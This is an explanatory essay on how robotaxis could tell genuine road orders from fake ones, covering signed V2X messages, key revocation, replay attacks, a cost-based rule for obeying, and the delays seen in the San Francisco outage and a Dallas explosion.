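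A geofencing message goes to a company, which then instructs its cars. With digital signatures, a car could check an order directly. Engineers have developed such a system for V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") messages, which cars exchange with one another and with roadside equipment. *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, a factsheet from the US Department of Transportation's ITS Joint Program Office, gives the basic rule that the sender signs each message and the receiver verifies the signature before acting on it. Applying this rule to a road closure would take four steps.

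1. A certificate authority, which the cars already trust, confirms that a road agency is what it claims to be. It issues a certificate that links the agency to a public key. The agency keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agency writes a message, such as "Pine Street closed between 3rd and 5th until 6 p.m.", and uses the private key to compute a signature from it.
3. The car uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one letter of the message, the check fails.
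4. If a thief steals the private key, the certificate authority adds the certificate to a list of revoked ones. Cars that have the new list reject anything the thief signs.

A valid signature isn't enough by itself, because an attacker could record yesterday's genuine closure and broadcast it again today. A careful car would accept message $m$ with signature $\sigma$ only if

$$\text{Verify}(k,m,\sigma)=1,\qquad t\in[t_1,t_2],\qquad m\in S,\qquad c\notin R$$

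Here $k$ is the agency's public key, $t$ is the current time, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the order. $c$ is the certificate, $S$ is the set of orders it allows its holder to give, and $R$ is the list of revoked certificates. For example, the $S$ for a city's parking department could exclude closing an interstate.

Revocation is the weakest step, because it takes time. Suppose a thief steals a key at noon, the agency notices at 3 p.m., and each car downloads a new list of revoked keys once a day. Some cars will trust the thief until 3 p.m. the next day. Certificates that expire after an hour would shorten this delay, but an agency would have to keep renewing them, perhaps during a disaster that had cut its network connection.

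The ability to exchange signed messages never became standard on American cars. NHTSA (2017) proposed requiring it in new cars, with rules for signing messages, reporting misbehavior and updating certificates. It warned that without a mandate, a critical mass of equipped cars would take many years to develop, "if ever". The agency never finalized the proposal. ITS America's *Connected Vehicle Privacy Brief* (2025) describes how many drivers do get road-work alerts over cellular networks, through the car or a phone. But these alerts inform drivers, and a car that receives one can't necessarily verify that a road agency sent it.

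Robotaxi companies need much less than a national system. A city could digitally sign its road closures and send them to a handful of companies, which are already connected to all their cars.

### What a signature can't settle

Verification works well against forged signs. In the parking-garage tests, a signature would have distinguished the researchers' stop sign from the city's. But someone still has to decide who gets a key. Uptane's *Government Notifications/Updates for Road Vehicles* (2020), a set of workshop slides, lists national, state and city bodies that might send notices to vehicles. If a state and a city send conflicting notices about whether a street is open, both signatures will be valid, so checking them won't show which notice a vehicle should follow.

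A valid signature shows that someone used the agency's key, but not that the right person used it or that the order was justified. A hoaxer could phone in a false bomb threat and get an honest dispatcher to send a genuine geofencing message. A police commander could declare an emergency to keep robotaxis away from a lawful protest. Similarly, checking the credentials of Milgram's experimenter would not have shown that his order went too far. A company with two minutes to respond can't investigate any of this, so it can only obey and let courts or officials review the order later.

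Most roadside orders have no signature. SFMTA's December letter describes police motorcycle escorts, where officers clear the way with whistles, spoken commands and arm signals. Robotaxis misunderstood these signals often enough that police began parking a motorcycle in front of each car to keep it from moving. Officers also reported robotaxis driving around them as they tried to close a lane. Officers in a fast-moving escort don't have time for a 30-second voice call to each car, and a geofence that ordered cars to leave would be too coarse when officers wanted them to stay still.

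Officers, in turn, can't always tell whether a car has accepted an order. The DMV dropped a proposal to require cars to show on the outside when they would stay stopped. At one crash in San Francisco, as many as six driverless cars stopped near an overturned vehicle, and the fire crew had to build barriers in case a driverless car moved.

### Stop on sight, verify before going

A combined design would let a car follow an order that looks official when doing so is the cautious choice, but require verification when a fake order could do serious harm. California's law includes part of this design, but the full version is an inference from the evidence here, not an established proposal.

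The rule for a stranger's wave through a red light applies to any order. Let $p$ be the probability that the sender is entitled to give the order. Let $C_f$ be the harm from obeying a fake order and $C_r$ the harm from ignoring a real one. The car does better on average by obeying when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C_f}{C_r}$$

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and driving past a real officer's raised arm does 100, the car should stop when $p$, the probability that the order is genuine, is above about 1%. If the harms are reversed, as they might be for an order to enter a closed road, the car should obey only when $p$ is above 99%. A signature from a well-protected key might provide that much certainty.

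| Order | On appearance alone | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises an arm | Stop and wait | Move off if police confirm that nobody is directing traffic there |
| A "road closed" sign that isn't on the map | Stay out and find another route | Enter if the road agency's signed message says it is open |
| Someone waves the car through a red light | Stay stopped | Go if police confirm the order and cross traffic has stopped |
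| A firefighter waves the car away from a hydrant | Move a few meters if the way is clear | Drive wherever the firefighter directs |

The car should sort orders by the harm a fake could do, and the last row shows why "stop" and "go" are only rough guides to that harm. Creeping forward a few meters does little harm if the firefighter is an impostor, while refusing could do a great deal if the firefighter is real. But a geofencing message that tells cars to leave an area can be risky, because a forged one could send hundreds of cars down the same street.

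This design needs a firm rule outside the learned model. A driving model might ignore signatures the way language models ignore role markers, because nearly all closures with signatures in its training data would also have cones and official signs. If separate software blocks the car from entering a closed road until a signature is verified, the model can't learn to ignore that requirement.

### The cost of waiting for proof

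Stopping is cautious only if nobody needs the space the car is blocking. When the December 2025 power cut hit about 30% of San Francisco, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three obstructed emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters heading to two fires found the road blocked. If a fire engine is behind the car, a needless stop might do 50 units of harm instead of 1, and the car should then stop for a stranger's raised arm only if $p$ is above one third.

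Checking who is speaking also takes time. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a robotaxi that blocked responders for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion. Part of the delay came from a remote worker asking for an officer's identification. That check would have been reasonable if the officer had wanted to send the car through a police cordon, but not if he only wanted it out of the way.

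A verified message could make such questions less necessary. With the invented numbers from the gesture example, official clothing alone gives odds of 7.5 to 1 that someone waving from the road has authority. If a dispatcher has already sent a verified message about an explosion at that address, the odds might start at 10 to 1, and the same clothing would raise them to 300 to 1. An impostor could still turn up at a real emergency, but could no longer choose when and where.

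Signatures would also help when many cars need an answer at once. During the power cut, the city's mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. If 1,500 cars each need one minute from one member of a team of 50, the last car waits half an hour. Every car could check the same signed message in well under a second, if the network still worked after the disaster.
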